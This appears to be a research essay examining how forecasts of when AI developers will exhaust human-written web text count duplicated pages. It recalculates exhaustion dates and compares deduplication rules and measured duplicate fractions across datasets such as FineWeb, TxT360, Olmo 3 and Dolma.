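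Epoch AI states in the summary that using filtered web data raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold, from about 10T tokens in 2022. That makes about 50T, but 20% of 510T is 102T. If half of the text were duplicates, removing them would leave 51T. A quality fraction below 20% or generous rounding could also explain the difference, and neither document describes deduplication at this step.

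The table shows the effective stock under each interpretation, starting from each of the two published values.

| | Starting from 300T | Starting from 400T |
|---|---|---|
| Quality range already allows for duplicates | 300T | 400T |
| Factor missing, d = 0.2 | 240T | 320T |
| Factor missing, d = 0.5 | 150T | 200T |
| Factor missing, d = 0.75 | 75T | 100T |

A duplicate fraction of 0.2 is close to the minimum derived from the Olmo 3 rate, and 0.5 is close to what the size of RefinedWeb implies. Either fraction would leave the stock well inside the published interval of 100T to 1,000T. A fraction of 0.75 would put the stock at or below the interval's lower bound.

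The choice of which pages to count affects the stock as much as even the highest of these fractions does. Counting only the 130T tokens in Common Crawl, instead of the 510T in Google's index, would reduce the stock by three-quarters.

### The 2028 date

Villalobos and colleagues compare the effective stock with an equal mix of historical and compute-based projections, the same two kinds they used in 2022. The historical projection now draws on about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The two projections nearly coincide until around 2030, then the compute-based one grows more slowly.

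A simple calculation reproduces the historical projection's published median of 2028. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10T tokens. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, growing to 400T tokens, an increase of 1.6 orders of magnitude, takes 4.2 years, and growing to 300T takes 3.9 years. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The date also depends on how developers use their computing power. They often "overtrain" models, training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues consider fivefold overtraining reasonable, which means using five times as many tokens per parameter as is most efficient for training. With the same computing power, this takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text and brings the date forward by a year. Failing to account for a duplicate fraction of 0.55 would change the ratio of text to demand by the same factor. Epoch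 AI calculated that with hundredfold overtraining, the text would have run out in 2025.

### A discount for email

Villalobos and colleagues make one explicit deduction for duplicate text, and it applies to data that the forecast leaves out. In an appendix on private text, they start from more than 300 billion emails a day, or around 100 trillion a year. Most of these are probably advertisements and newsletters that go to many people at once, so they assume that only 10% are unique:

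100T emails × 10% × 50 words ÷ 0.8 words per token = 625T tokens a year

Without the deduction, email would come to 6,250T tokens a year, about twelve times the raw stock of the indexed web. Epoch AI calls the 10% figure conservative but cites no measurement for it.

Epoch AI deducts nothing for forwarded messages on WhatsApp or for reposts on Facebook and Twitter. It also makes no deduction for copied text in its alternative estimate of the whole web, which starts from the number of internet users. For that estimate, Epoch AI assumes that people uploaded between 180T and 500T tokens of text in 2024 and arrives at a total of 3,100T.

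Epoch AI also adjusted for repetition in other kinds of data. It noted that at most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person, so it reduced petabytes of genetic sequences to the equivalent of tens of trillions of tokens. For audio, it tried to count only recordings that don't repeat the sound of a video or the text of a book.

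## How do other forecasts treat duplicated text?

Outside the two papers by Villalobos and colleagues, most forecasts give no rule for handling duplicates. Forecasters tend to base the stock on a dataset's headline size or a round guess, so they count any copies too. One blog estimates that full deduplication would remove three-quarters of its main dataset, but still includes the copies in its total. A well-known essay quotes a deduplicated figure, but most of the reduction in size probably came from discarding low-quality text.

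### Half the text, a quarter of the computing power

The earliest of these forecasts is a 2022 blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. While building its Chinchilla language model, DeepMind found that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Larger models therefore need proportionally more text.

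Villalobos and colleagues cited the post in 2022 for its argument that training data would soon hold back language models, and again in 2024, when they specified high-quality data. Neither citation includes an estimate of the stock of text, a rule for counting duplicates or an exhaustion year from the post, so there is no date to adjust for duplication.

Several later forecasts use the Chinchilla ratio to turn a stock of text into a limit on computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so with D tokens and D/20 parameters:

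C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

With 10T tokens, for example, the best model has 500 billion parameters and takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If half of those tokens are copies and the developer removes them, the limit on training operations falls to a quarter of that number.

A forecast in units of computing power is less sensitive to duplicates than it looks. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the text needed for training only doubles, so halving the stock of text brings the limit forward by one year whether the forecast is measured in text or computing power.

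### A 15T dataset with 4T of unique text

In May 2024, the blog Educating Silicon added up the world's text source by source and concluded that high-quality public text might reach 100T to 200T tokens. The estimate starts from FineWeb, a filtered English dataset of 15T tokens drawn from Common Crawl. FineWeb's builders kept many duplicates because full deduplication had made their models worse. The blog estimates that full deduplication would remove about 75% of the dataset and leave 3T to 4T tokens.

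The blog counts FineWeb as 15T tokens, copies included, because "this is what people train on", but says the smaller count without copies is more comparable with the rest of its list. Its estimate for all the world's distinct books is 21T tokens, which is 1.4 times FineWeb with the copies and about six times FineWeb without them.

The copies also carry over into the estimate for other languages. About 45% of Common Crawl is in English, so Educating Silicon infers that 15T tokens of English imply another 18T of similar quality in other languages. For web pages outside Common Crawl, it guesses a further 30T to 75T in English, from what it calls "extremely crude reasoning". Two short sums then reproduce its upper limit for all languages:

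(15T + 30T) ÷ 0.45 = 100T

(15T + 75T) ÷ 0.45 = 200T

Replacing FineWeb's 15T with 3.75T lowers the result to between 75T and 175T. The guess for the rest of the web may also include duplicates. It is exactly two to five times FineWeb's headline size, so it may have been scaled up from that figure. If three-quarters of that text is also duplicate, only 25T to 50T remains.

The blog assumes that each new generation of models needs ten times as much data. It concludes that GPT-5 might manage mostly by collecting more text, while GPT-6 would need synthetic data (text written by AI models) or some other new idea. It estimates GPT-4's dataset at 6.5T tokens, so GPT-5 would need 65T. A stock of 75T would just cover that, but with a stock of 25T to 50T, developers would need synthetic data a generation earlier.

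That conclusion depends on the 65T being unique text. If developers keep duplicates at FineWeb's rate, a 65T dataset contains about 16T of unique text, which the smaller stock can supply.

Educating Silicon is much stricter about messages and social media:

- Email: it starts from 350 billion messages a day, removes spam, then removes another 75% because many emails have several recipients. That leaves 11 billion, or about 3%. Villalobos and colleagues kept 10%.
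- Instant messages: it halves the number, because a message to a group chat arrives many times.
- Weibo, a Chinese social network: users post 1.2 times a day, or 0.85 times without reposts. The blog's total of 29T words matches the lower rate.

For public code, the blog counts 0.78T tokens but notes that removing near-duplicates more strictly and including only common programming languages would together halve that. None of this has much effect on the estimate of 100T to 200T tokens, which comes almost entirely from web pages, because the blog does not remove duplicates from those.

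### How much of the fall from 100T to 30T is deduplication?

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he puts Common Crawl at more than 100T raw tokens and writes that "a relatively simple deduplication leads to 30T tokens". Because Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15T tokens, he infers that the model "would already be using basically all the data".

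By the numbers in Aschenbrenner's essay, Llama 3 used about half of the text. At the growth rate in Villalobos and colleagues' forecast, datasets would cover the other half in under ten months, so the essay's inference is imprecise but close. Aschenbrenner gives no exhaustion year. He warns that developers could hit serious bottlenecks "very soon", but he expects them to find a way around the shortage.

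The essay does not name the dataset behind the two figures, but they match RedPajama-V2, from the company Together AI. *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023) reports 30T "filtered and deduplicated" tokens, from more than 100T raw tokens in 84 Common Crawl snapshots. The essay mentions only the deduplication, but the filtering removed far more.

Together AI ran the snapshots through CCNet, the software that Wenzek and colleagues described. CCNet scores each document by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it, and sorts the documents into a head, a middle and a tail. According to Anil Keshwani's notes on *RedPajama-Data-v2*, dropping the tail removed 60% of the tokens. Deduplicating the head and middle then removed roughly 40% of what was left. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, describe a 50T subset with quality scores, which fits as the size between the two steps:

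125T × 0.4 = 50T after dropping the tail

50T × 0.6 = 30T after removing duplicates

The 125T figure is inferred from the other figures and is consistent with "more than 100T". Of the 95T tokens removed, about 75T were low-quality text and only 20T were duplicates.

If Aschenbrenner's figures come from this dataset, the duplicate fraction is about 0.4, not the 0.7 that a fall from 100T to 30T suggests. At that rate, deduplication alone would leave about 75T tokens. Llama 3's 15T would be a fifth of that, although much of the additional text would be low quality.

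A forecaster who used 0.7 as the duplicate fraction and then applied a quality fraction would remove the low-quality text twice. With Epoch AI's raw stock of 510T tokens and a quality fraction of 0.2, a duplicate fraction of 0.7 leaves 31T, while 0.4 leaves 61T.

The 0.4 probably comes from a lenient rule. Together AI removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already seen, which normally catches only exact copies. It also published a signature for each document so that users could remove near-duplicates at a threshold of their choice. A stricter rule that removed near-duplicates too would reduce the 30T further.

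The "raw" text may also be missing some duplicates already. CCNet normally removes repeated paragraphs before it scores a document, and Together AI's records list each document's length before repeated lines were removed. The share of duplicates in the original pages could therefore be higher than 0.4.

The inference about Llama 3 also treats Common Crawl as the whole supply, and RedPajama-V2 covers only five of Common Crawl's languages. Educating Silicon at first assumed that Common Crawl held most of the useful web text, then corrected this after several readers objected. Counting the pages in Google's much larger index would make Llama 3's share of the supply even smaller.

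### From raw tokens to "unique text"

Epoch AI's August 2024 report on scaling through 2030 reuses the June paper's raw stock but calls it tokens "after deduplication" in the main text and words of "unique text" in the introduction.

The underlying estimate appears to be the same. Epoch AI uses two quadrillion (2,000T) tokens of indexed web text for its high-end scenario and cites the June paper, whose range for the raw stock ends at 2,100T tokens. "Words" is therefore probably a mistake for "tokens".

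Taken literally, the change of unit would raise the stock by a quarter, which would delay exhaustion by only about four months at the report's rate of growth.

The label matters more because the stock probably still contains copies at different addresses, which a reader who trusts the label won't subtract. Epoch AI calculates that 500T tokens is about 30 times the largest known training dataset. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on 30 times the data should have 30 times the parameters, so training it takes 900 times the computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that "data wall" in about five years, or around 2029.

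The table repeats the calculation for a stock that still contains duplicates, assuming that the largest existing datasets do not.

| Duplicate fraction of the 500T | Unique stock | Growth in data | Growth in computing power | Years to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500T | 30 times | 900 times | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 400T | 24 times | 576 times | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 250T | 15 times | 225 times | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 125T | 7.5 times | 56 times | 2.9 |

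The penalty for poor quality has no net effect on this calculation because the gain from training for multiple epochs cancels it out. The report's wider estimate, which adds images and video, does include an adjustment for quality. Its high-end scenario assumes that a stock of 6,000T tokens of text and visual data doubles by 2030, that 80% is removed for poor quality, and that models train on the rest for ten epochs, which gives about 20,000T tokens.

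Epoch AI supports the 80% with FineWeb's discard rate, which includes duplicates. The mistaken label and this broad penalty may therefore partly cancel out.

The report estimates that 400T to 20,000T tokens will be available by 2030, counting all types of data. It projects that electrical power and chip production will limit training before data does. Duplicated text could change that conclusion only towards the low end of the range, where the supply of data is not much larger than training would need.

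### Guessed stocks and many passes

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, starts by estimating how much text the largest planned computers could use, then asks whether that much exists. He acknowledges that his figures for the stock are guesses, and he gives no rule for counting duplicates in any of them.

Nesov's *Musings on Text Data Wall* (2024) supposes that 100T tokens are worth keeping and that a developer trains on them 20 times, for a total of 2,000T. Using that much text efficiently would take about 10,000 times the computing power of the original GPT-4. With the chips due in 2025, the hardware would cost about $800 billion. Nesov gives no year but thinks it "plausibly not too far away".

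He also considers a larger stock of 250T tokens from crawling the web. He suggests that training five times on the best 50T might work better than training once on all 250T. He cites an experiment in which researchers got better results from training twice on the better half of a dataset than from training once on all of it.

Duplicates could make 20 passes less useful than Nesov assumes. If half of the 100T tokens are copies, the model reads 50T tokens of unique text an average of 40 times. A page that appears four times is read 80 times, and Nesov cites small experiments in which results began to worsen after about 60 repetitions. A developer who limited each unique text to 20 readings would have 1,000T tokens to train on instead of 2,000T, enough for a quarter of the computing power.

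The forecast is at least as uncertain about demand. Nesov notes that the best ratio for very large models could be anywhere from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. For a given amount of computing power, the high end of that range requires √10, or about 3.2, times as much text as the low end. Duplicates would have to make up almost 70% of the text to reduce the supply by the same factor.

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov expects natural text to run out around 2029. This is sooner than the Chinchilla ratio would suggest because many new models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. A very sparse model might need 240 tokens per active parameter, twelve times the Chinchilla ratio. On that assumption, a large model trained in 2026 would need 400T tokens, and one trained in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400T.

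Nesov puts unfiltered Common Crawl up to 2023 at about 240T tokens, which presumably includes repeat visits to the same pages. He also cites the training datasets of two recent models, Qwen 3 (36T tokens) and Llama 4 Scout (40T). Five passes over 40T tokens make 200T, half of what the 2026 model would need. If the 40T already contains copies, five passes over it would be less useful than five passes over unique text.

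Nesov suggests training in 2028 or 2029 on 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, but doubts that this would work well. He thinks repetition is useful up to about 15 passes, which would cap training at 1,500 trillion tokens. If half of the 100 trillion tokens are duplicates, the cap falls to 750 trillion. He expects computing power to grow 3.55-fold a year, so the text required would grow about 1.9-fold a year. Developers would therefore reach the lower cap about a year earlier, in 2027 or 2028.

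In the comments on the post, readers debated a stricter idea of duplication. One argued that huge datasets are repetitive even without copied text. Twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation may teach a model little more about it than ten. If the aim is to teach a model to work out what a building is for, descriptions of 10,000 churches may amount to the same exercise 10,000 times.

One commenter replied that the usual scaling laws already allow for this, because they predict only small gains from more ordinary text. Another added that even unoriginal text contains further examples of rare facts, which a model may have seen too rarely to learn. These are good reasons not to subtract every text that repeats a known idea. However, the scaling laws assume that additional text resembles the earlier text. If developers use the best text first, the rest could be worth less than the laws predict.

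### Forecasts since 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the stock of public human text at between 100T and 1,000T tokens. If current trends continue, developers could use all of it in a single training run before 2030, especially if they overtrain their models. The estimate comes with no explanation of how duplicates were counted. The range matches the 90% interval for the effective stock in the June 2024 paper, so it probably uses the same page count and includes the same duplicates.

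At the report's dataset growth rate of 2.7-fold a year, the low and high ends of the range are 2.3 years apart. Halving the stock to remove duplicates would bring the exhaustion date forward by about eight months.

Epoch AI does not expect a shortage of human text to stop AI from scaling. Multimodal data might increase the supply tenfold or more, and developers can generate text with their models. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or around 36 trillion a year.

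Forethought's more recent *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a lack of data could stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI research, but does not consider the stock of web text. It accepts that limited high-quality internet text was one reason for progress to slow in 2025, but finds that new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, kept up the overall pace.

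Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to become a bottleneck, because better software achieves the same results with less data. This argument does not use an estimate of the token stock or a rule for handling duplicates, so counting duplicates differently would not affect it.

### The forecasts compared

The table covers the forecasts that state a stock.

| Forecast | Stock in tokens | Duplicate rule | Where the rule applies |
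|---|---|---|---|
| Educating Silicon, May 2024 | 100T to 200T | Full deduplication, estimated to remove 75% of FineWeb | Nowhere: the total keeps the copies |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 30T, from over 100T raw | "Relatively simple deduplication", probably of exact copies | Probably after quality filtering |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 500T | "After deduplication", apparently one count per address | In the page count |
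| Nesov, 2024 | 100T, or 50T chosen from 250T | None | Nowhere |
| Nesov, 2025 | 100T for 2028–29 | None | Nowhere |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 100T to 1,000T | None stated | Probably in the 2024 page count |

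## How much of the web is duplicate under strict and lenient rules?

Measured duplicate fractions for Common Crawl text range from about a quarter to about nine-tenths. Most of that spread comes from whether duplicates are removed within each snapshot or across all snapshots. A forecast that counts each web address once, as Epoch AI's 2024 forecast does, should use a lower fraction, because its count already leaves out repeat crawls of the same address. For such a count, the evidence supports a duplicate fraction, d, between about 0.15 and 0.6.

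### How software finds near-duplicates

Software can find identical documents by comparing their hashes, but near-duplicates are harder to find. A collection of 40 billion documents contains about 8 × 10²⁰ pairs, too many to compare one by one. Most dataset builders therefore use MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. It estimates how similar two documents are from a small set of numbers for each.

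The software first breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used five-word sequences, so a 400-word news story has 396 of them. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together.

A hash function then turns every sequence into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and if the documents share that sequence, they keep the same number. The chance of a match is therefore s.

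A single agreement is weak evidence, so the software repeats this with many hash functions. FineWeb's builders used 112 and sorted the results into 14 bands of 8 numbers each. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each:

- The chance that every number in one band agrees is s^r.
- The chance that no band agrees completely is (1 − s^r)^b.
- The chance that the documents match is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

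Two documents with a similarity of 0.75 match in any given band with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. All 14 bands fail to match with probability 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the documents match 77% of the time. That rate is 98.8% at a similarity of 0.85 and only 5% at 0.5.

MinHash therefore has no sharp threshold. FineWeb's settings target documents that are at least 75% similar, but they also catch many pairs below that level and miss some above it. The builders of RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which takes much more computing but gives a steeper cut-off:

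| Similarity | Match with FineWeb's settings | Match with RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Almost 100% |

Both rules have about the same nominal threshold, but FineWeb's removes almost twice as many of the pairs that are 70% similar. The fraction of text counted as "near-duplicates at 75%" can therefore vary with the settings, even when the text is the same.

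The measured share of duplicates also depends on how well the software strips menus and notices from a page. Suppose two newspapers run the same 400-word agency story, and each page adds different words around it. With 50 added words on each page, the similarity is 396 ÷ 496, or 0.80, and FineWeb's settings catch the pair 92% of the time. With 100 added words, the similarity falls to 0.66 and the chance of a catch to 42%. With 200, the chance is 5%, although the story still makes up two-thirds of each page.

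Matches can also form chains. If page A matched page B and page B matched page C, FineWeb's deduplication put all three in one cluster and kept one at random, even if A and C had too little in common to match directly. *Olmo 3* reports a more careful method, which calculated the similarity of the documents in each cluster MinHash suggested and discarded false matches.

### FineWeb at 4T tokens and at 20T

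FineWeb tests both a strict and a lenient deduplication rule on the same 36T tokens of text. This is what remained of 96 Common Crawl snapshots after removing non-English pages, adult sites, and text that failed basic quality checks.

Hugging Face, the company that made FineWeb, began with global deduplication, assuming that more deduplication is always better, according to its longer account. It worked backwards from the newest snapshot, removing any document that matched another in the same snapshot or a newer one. Only 4T tokens remained, a duplicate fraction of 0.89. The oldest snapshots lost more than 90% of their text because they were compared with almost the whole archive.

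To see whether this helped, Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion of the 4 trillion tokens and tested it on benchmarks for knowledge and common-sense reasoning. It did little better than a model trained on text with all its duplicates left in, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

They then examined a snapshot from late 2013, from which global deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on that and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

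The 31 billion and 171 billion tokens add up to about 200 billion tokens of distinct text in the snapshot, about 85% of which also appeared in a newer snapshot.

Penedo and colleagues next deduplicated each snapshot separately, with the same MinHash settings. This left 20T tokens, for a duplicate fraction of 0.44. A model trained on a sample of this text matched RefinedWeb's performance. They also tried applying several lighter global rules after the per-snapshot deduplication. The table shows how much text each version kept.

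| Rule | Tokens left | d |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 36T | 0 |
| Near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20T | 0.44 |
| The same, then one copy per address | 5.6T | 0.84 |
| The same, then one copy of each line | 4.4T | 0.88 |
| The same, then one copy of each run of three lines | 3.7T | 0.90 |
| Near-duplicates across all snapshots | 4T | 0.89 |

Penedo and colleagues chose to deduplicate each snapshot separately for FineWeb because models trained on the resulting 20 trillion tokens did better than those trained on any of the versions with lighter global deduplication. Further quality filters then reduced the 20 trillion tokens to the published 15 trillion.

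### Why the lenient rule trained better models

The result from the 2013 snapshot arose because global deduplication kept the newer copy of each page. If a useful article stayed online for ten years, deduplication removed it from the 2013 snapshot and kept it in a later one. The 2013 snapshot was left largely with text that no later crawl had found again, and much of that was junk.

The choice of deduplication rule changes the share of useful pages in the dataset. Suppose ten snapshots each contain the same 100 useful articles, and 100 pages of advertising keywords appear in one snapshot each. Per-snapshot deduplication keeps 1,000 captures of the articles and 100 keyword pages, so 91% of the dataset is useful. Global deduplication, the stricter rule, keeps 100 of each, so the useful share falls to 50%. A training sample of fixed size therefore contains far more keyword pages under the stricter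 rule.

This archive has only 200 distinct pages under either rule. The training results are therefore good evidence about which mix of text suits a model, but they don't show whether FineWeb holds 20T tokens of distinct text. It held about 4T distinct tokens before the last filters when the same MinHash test was applied globally.

The experiment also used too little text to show forecasters what happens when training requires more than the strict dataset contains. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens, which is 9% of the strict dataset and under 2% of the lenient one. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take five passes over the strict dataset, and Penedo and colleagues did not compare that with one pass over the lenient dataset.

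They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing large clusters, some with hundreds of thousands of copies, that appear in every snapshot, and that removing the last few copies of a page may do harm. They add that better quality filters might weaken this effect by removing the junk directly. If so, the case for the lenient rule depends partly on how good the filters were in 2024.

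### Common Crawl's own counts

Common Crawl publishes the number of page captures, addresses and distinct page contents in its archive. It labels a capture "new" if it is the first visit to an address, "revisit" if an earlier crawl captured the address, and "duplicate" if the same crawl had already captured it.

Dataset builders sometimes count revisited web pages as duplicates, even though the text may have changed since the earlier visit. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a paper on a language model for Indian languages, notes that Common Crawl had already visited about 2 billion of the 3 billion pages in a typical snapshot, and concludes that about 66% of each snapshot is duplicate content.

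About 70% of all captures repeat an address, while almost no raw page content recurs between snapshots. Extracted text is a better basis than either count for forecasting training data. By that measure, *Olmo 3* found that about two-thirds of documents in 104 snapshots of filtered English text were exact copies. Removing identical documents within each snapshot eliminated 24% of the total, and removing them across snapshots eliminated another 43%.

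*Olmo 3* and the FineWeb experiment together separate the effect of the rule from the effect of scope.

| What counts as a copy | Within each snapshot | Across all snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text (Olmo 3's web pages, share of documents) | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Near-duplicate (FineWeb, share of tokens) | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Widening the scope adds over 40 percentage points in both rows, while switching from identical text to near-duplicates adds only about 20. The comparison is approximate because the two datasets used different filters and units, but the difference is large.

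Much of the effect of scope comes from the crawler returning to the same pages. FineWeb's rule of keeping one copy per address removed 71.5% of the 20T tokens, almost exactly the share of repeat captures in the whole archive. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of articles from state-run media, reports a similar reduction. The collection started from text deduplicated only within snapshots, and keeping only the latest capture of each address cut the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, a fall of 73%. The paper notes that state media article pages tend to stay constant, so most of the removed captures were probably true copies.

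The part in other languages shrank by only 5%, from 39 million articles to 37 million, probably because its source text had already been deduplicated across snapshots. The same rule can therefore give a d of 0.73 or 0.05, depending on what had already been removed.

### Later datasets that use the strict rule

Since FineWeb, several teams have deduplicated Common Crawl globally and reported good results. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes the largest such effort, a dataset called TxT360. It started with 48.83 billion filtered documents, nearly all from 99 snapshots. Removing exact copies left 40.21 billion. Using MinHash to remove near-copies across the whole collection then left about 6.4 billion web documents, so about 87% of the filtered documents were duplicates.

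Those documents hold 3.5T words, or about 4.4T tokens at Epoch AI's conversion rate. FineWeb's strict version had 4T tokens. The two teams used different filters and MinHash settings, so their similar totals are some evidence that Common Crawl holds roughly 4T tokens of good English text after strict deduplication.

*TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) then deliberately puts copies back. It gives a page with two to five copies a weight of three, and raises the weight in steps to ten for pages with more than 1,000 copies. Because good pages tend to persist, the copy count is a useful signal, and the weights preserve it without letting the crawler determine the amount of repetition. The paper reports that a dataset of more than 15T tokens built this way outperformed FineWeb on several key measures.

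This result fits the explanation based on the mix of text. If copies help because they give more weight to good pages, a developer should be able to remove them all and get the same benefit by giving those pages more weight directly. The result also means that a training set of 15T tokens can be built from less than 7.5T tokens of distinct text.

Strict deduplication does not guarantee a better model. In the discussion *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, TxT360's makers reported a preliminary comparison with DCLM-baseline, a rival web dataset. After about 800 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM-baseline scored about 36% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while one trained on TxT360 scored close to chance. On another test the two did about equally well. How the builders select pages can evidently matter more than which deduplication rule they use.

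*FineWeb2* (2025), a later dataset from the FineWeb team, used the strict rule for other languages, applying the same MinHash settings to all the text in each language at once. Models trained on the deduplicated text generally did better than models trained on the original text, although the gain varied a lot between languages. This comparison did not include per-snapshot deduplication, so it does not overturn the earlier finding that the per-snapshot method works better for English.

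Other dataset builders have chosen rules between the strict and lenient ones. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) built the 24T-token dataset in *Essential-Web v1.0* by removing identical documents across 101 snapshots but near-duplicates only within each snapshot. That dataset and a 4T-token one built with the strict rule may cover much the same web pages, although their filters also differ.

### A larger sample contains a larger share of duplicates

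None of these fractions applies directly to the whole web, because d depends on how much text the software compares. A web of 1,000 pages made up of 500 identical pairs has a true duplicate fraction of 0.5. A random sample of 100 of those pages would leave out the copies of most pages in it. It would contain only about five complete pairs, so its duplicate fraction would be about 0.05. In a sample of 500 pages, the fraction would be about 0.25.

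Penedo and colleagues simulated 100 snapshots, each containing the same 200 billion tokens with no duplicates within a snapshot, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. They then drew samples and counted how often each document appeared. In a sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document was unique. At 100 billion, many appeared twice, and at 1 trillion, most appeared up to eight times.

The duplicate fraction of such a sample follows from simple probability. If a sample takes a share f of the total, then:

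d = 1 − [1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰] ÷ 100f

| Tokens sampled | Share of the total | d in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005% | Under 0.01 |
| 100 billion | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| 350 billion | 1.75% | 0.53 |
| 1T | 5% | 0.80 |
| 20T | 100% | 0.99 |

Penedo and colleagues point out that this case is deliberately extreme, because real snapshots are not copies of one another. But a test of 1 billion tokens from this archive would find hardly any duplicates, which shows how badly a small sample can understate duplication.

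A test on real text found the same pattern. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) split 2.5 billion documents from Olmo 3's pool of training text into 100 equal batches. They checked each batch for near-duplicates, both within the batch and against all earlier ones. The share they removed rose from about 2% of the first batch to about 40% of the last. Duplicates within a batch stayed at about the same level, so the increase came from having more earlier text to compare against.

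The Olmo 3 team had already removed near-duplicates from this pool, but they had split the documents into 32 parts and run MinHash on each part separately. If they assigned documents at random, two near-duplicates had only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a project for comparing web datasets, found the same weakness in a version of RefinedWeb that its developers had deduplicated in 16 parts. A single pass over the whole dataset removed another 45% of the documents.

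A full pass of the near-duplicate rule in *Olmo 3* would therefore give a reduction of at least 75%. The remaining web pages hold 8.1T tokens, about twice as many as the strict versions of FineWeb and TxT360. If a full pass removed 45% of those tokens, about 4.5T would remain, close to the totals for the other two datasets.

Some of the increase with sample size comes from false matches, however. With FineWeb's settings, two documents that are only 50% similar match 5% of the time. If a document has ten others this similar to it in the collection, it has a 42% chance of matching at least one of them. A larger collection contains more of these loosely similar documents, so MinHash removes more pages that are not really copies. FineWeb's chained clusters have the same effect. A strict global figure such as 0.89 may therefore be somewhat too high, even for the text it describes.

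The number of snapshots matters in the same way as the number of documents. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for making training data, pooled only two snapshots and discarded about 34% of the content as near-duplicate. Its rule differed from FineWeb's, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but two snapshots clearly contain far fewer repeat visits to the same pages than FineWeb's 96.

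### What filtering and sampling do to the estimate

Quality filtering before deduplication can move the measured d in either direction. *Olmo 3* reports that length filters alone removed 40% of all documents. Many very short pages are error messages or login forms, which probably have huge numbers of near-identical copies, so removing them first would lower the measured d. But the 2013 snapshot suggests that good text recurs more across crawls than junk does, so a filter that keeps good text could raise d.

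*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset of 3T tokens, provides a rare measurement of duplication before quality filtering. It first kept one copy per address, which removed 53.2% of documents. It then removed documents with identical text, including empty pages, which took out 14.9% of the remainder. Repeat crawls of the same address therefore made up a much larger share of the unfiltered web pages than exact copies at different addresses.

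The unit of measurement can also matter, because *Olmo 3*, *K2-V2* and *Dolma* count documents, while a forecast needs a count of tokens. If short pages have more copies than long ones, the share of documents removed will exceed the share of tokens removed. *DataComp-LM* found that the two rates diverge as the collection grows.

The figures from FineWeb, TxT360 and Olmo 3 are also limited to English text, which makes up less than half of Common Crawl. A language with fewer sites might have less duplication because less news is copied, or more because it has more machine-translated templates.

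The largest uncertainty concerns pages that Common Crawl has never visited. The crawler does not draw pages at random, and Common Crawl says it is hard to work out what share of even a single website it has captured. When three of its engineers modeled the archive as repeated draws from one uniform population of sites, the model did not fit. They had to add a persistent core, which the crawler finds repeatedly, and a surrounding shell, which it samples less regularly.

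The duplicates that FineWeb removed across snapshots come disproportionately from that core. Pages the crawler never visited cannot add duplicates through repeat visits, but many may copy text from other pages. For example, a crawler with a limited budget tends to skip some of a shop's many pages for different combinations of size and colour, which probably repeat text already in the archive. It can also easily miss old forum discussions, whose text may exist nowhere else. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of page is more common.

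### A range for the forecasts

For a stock that counts each web address once, the most useful measurements of duplication exclude repeat visits to the same address. Three values cover the plausible range.

The low value for the duplicate share is 0.15, from *Dolma*, and counts only documents whose text is identical to that of a page at another address. It misses copies such as a news story republished under a different headline, so it is too low if the aim is to count text that a model would learn something new from.

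The middle value is 0.45, from FineWeb's rule of removing near-duplicates within each snapshot. Recent snapshots contain very few repeated addresses, so nearly all their near-duplicates are pages at different addresses, which a count of addresses fails to remove. The many repeated addresses in a few old snapshots make the average slightly too high as an estimate of these duplicates, but each snapshot is a small sample of the web, which makes the average too low.

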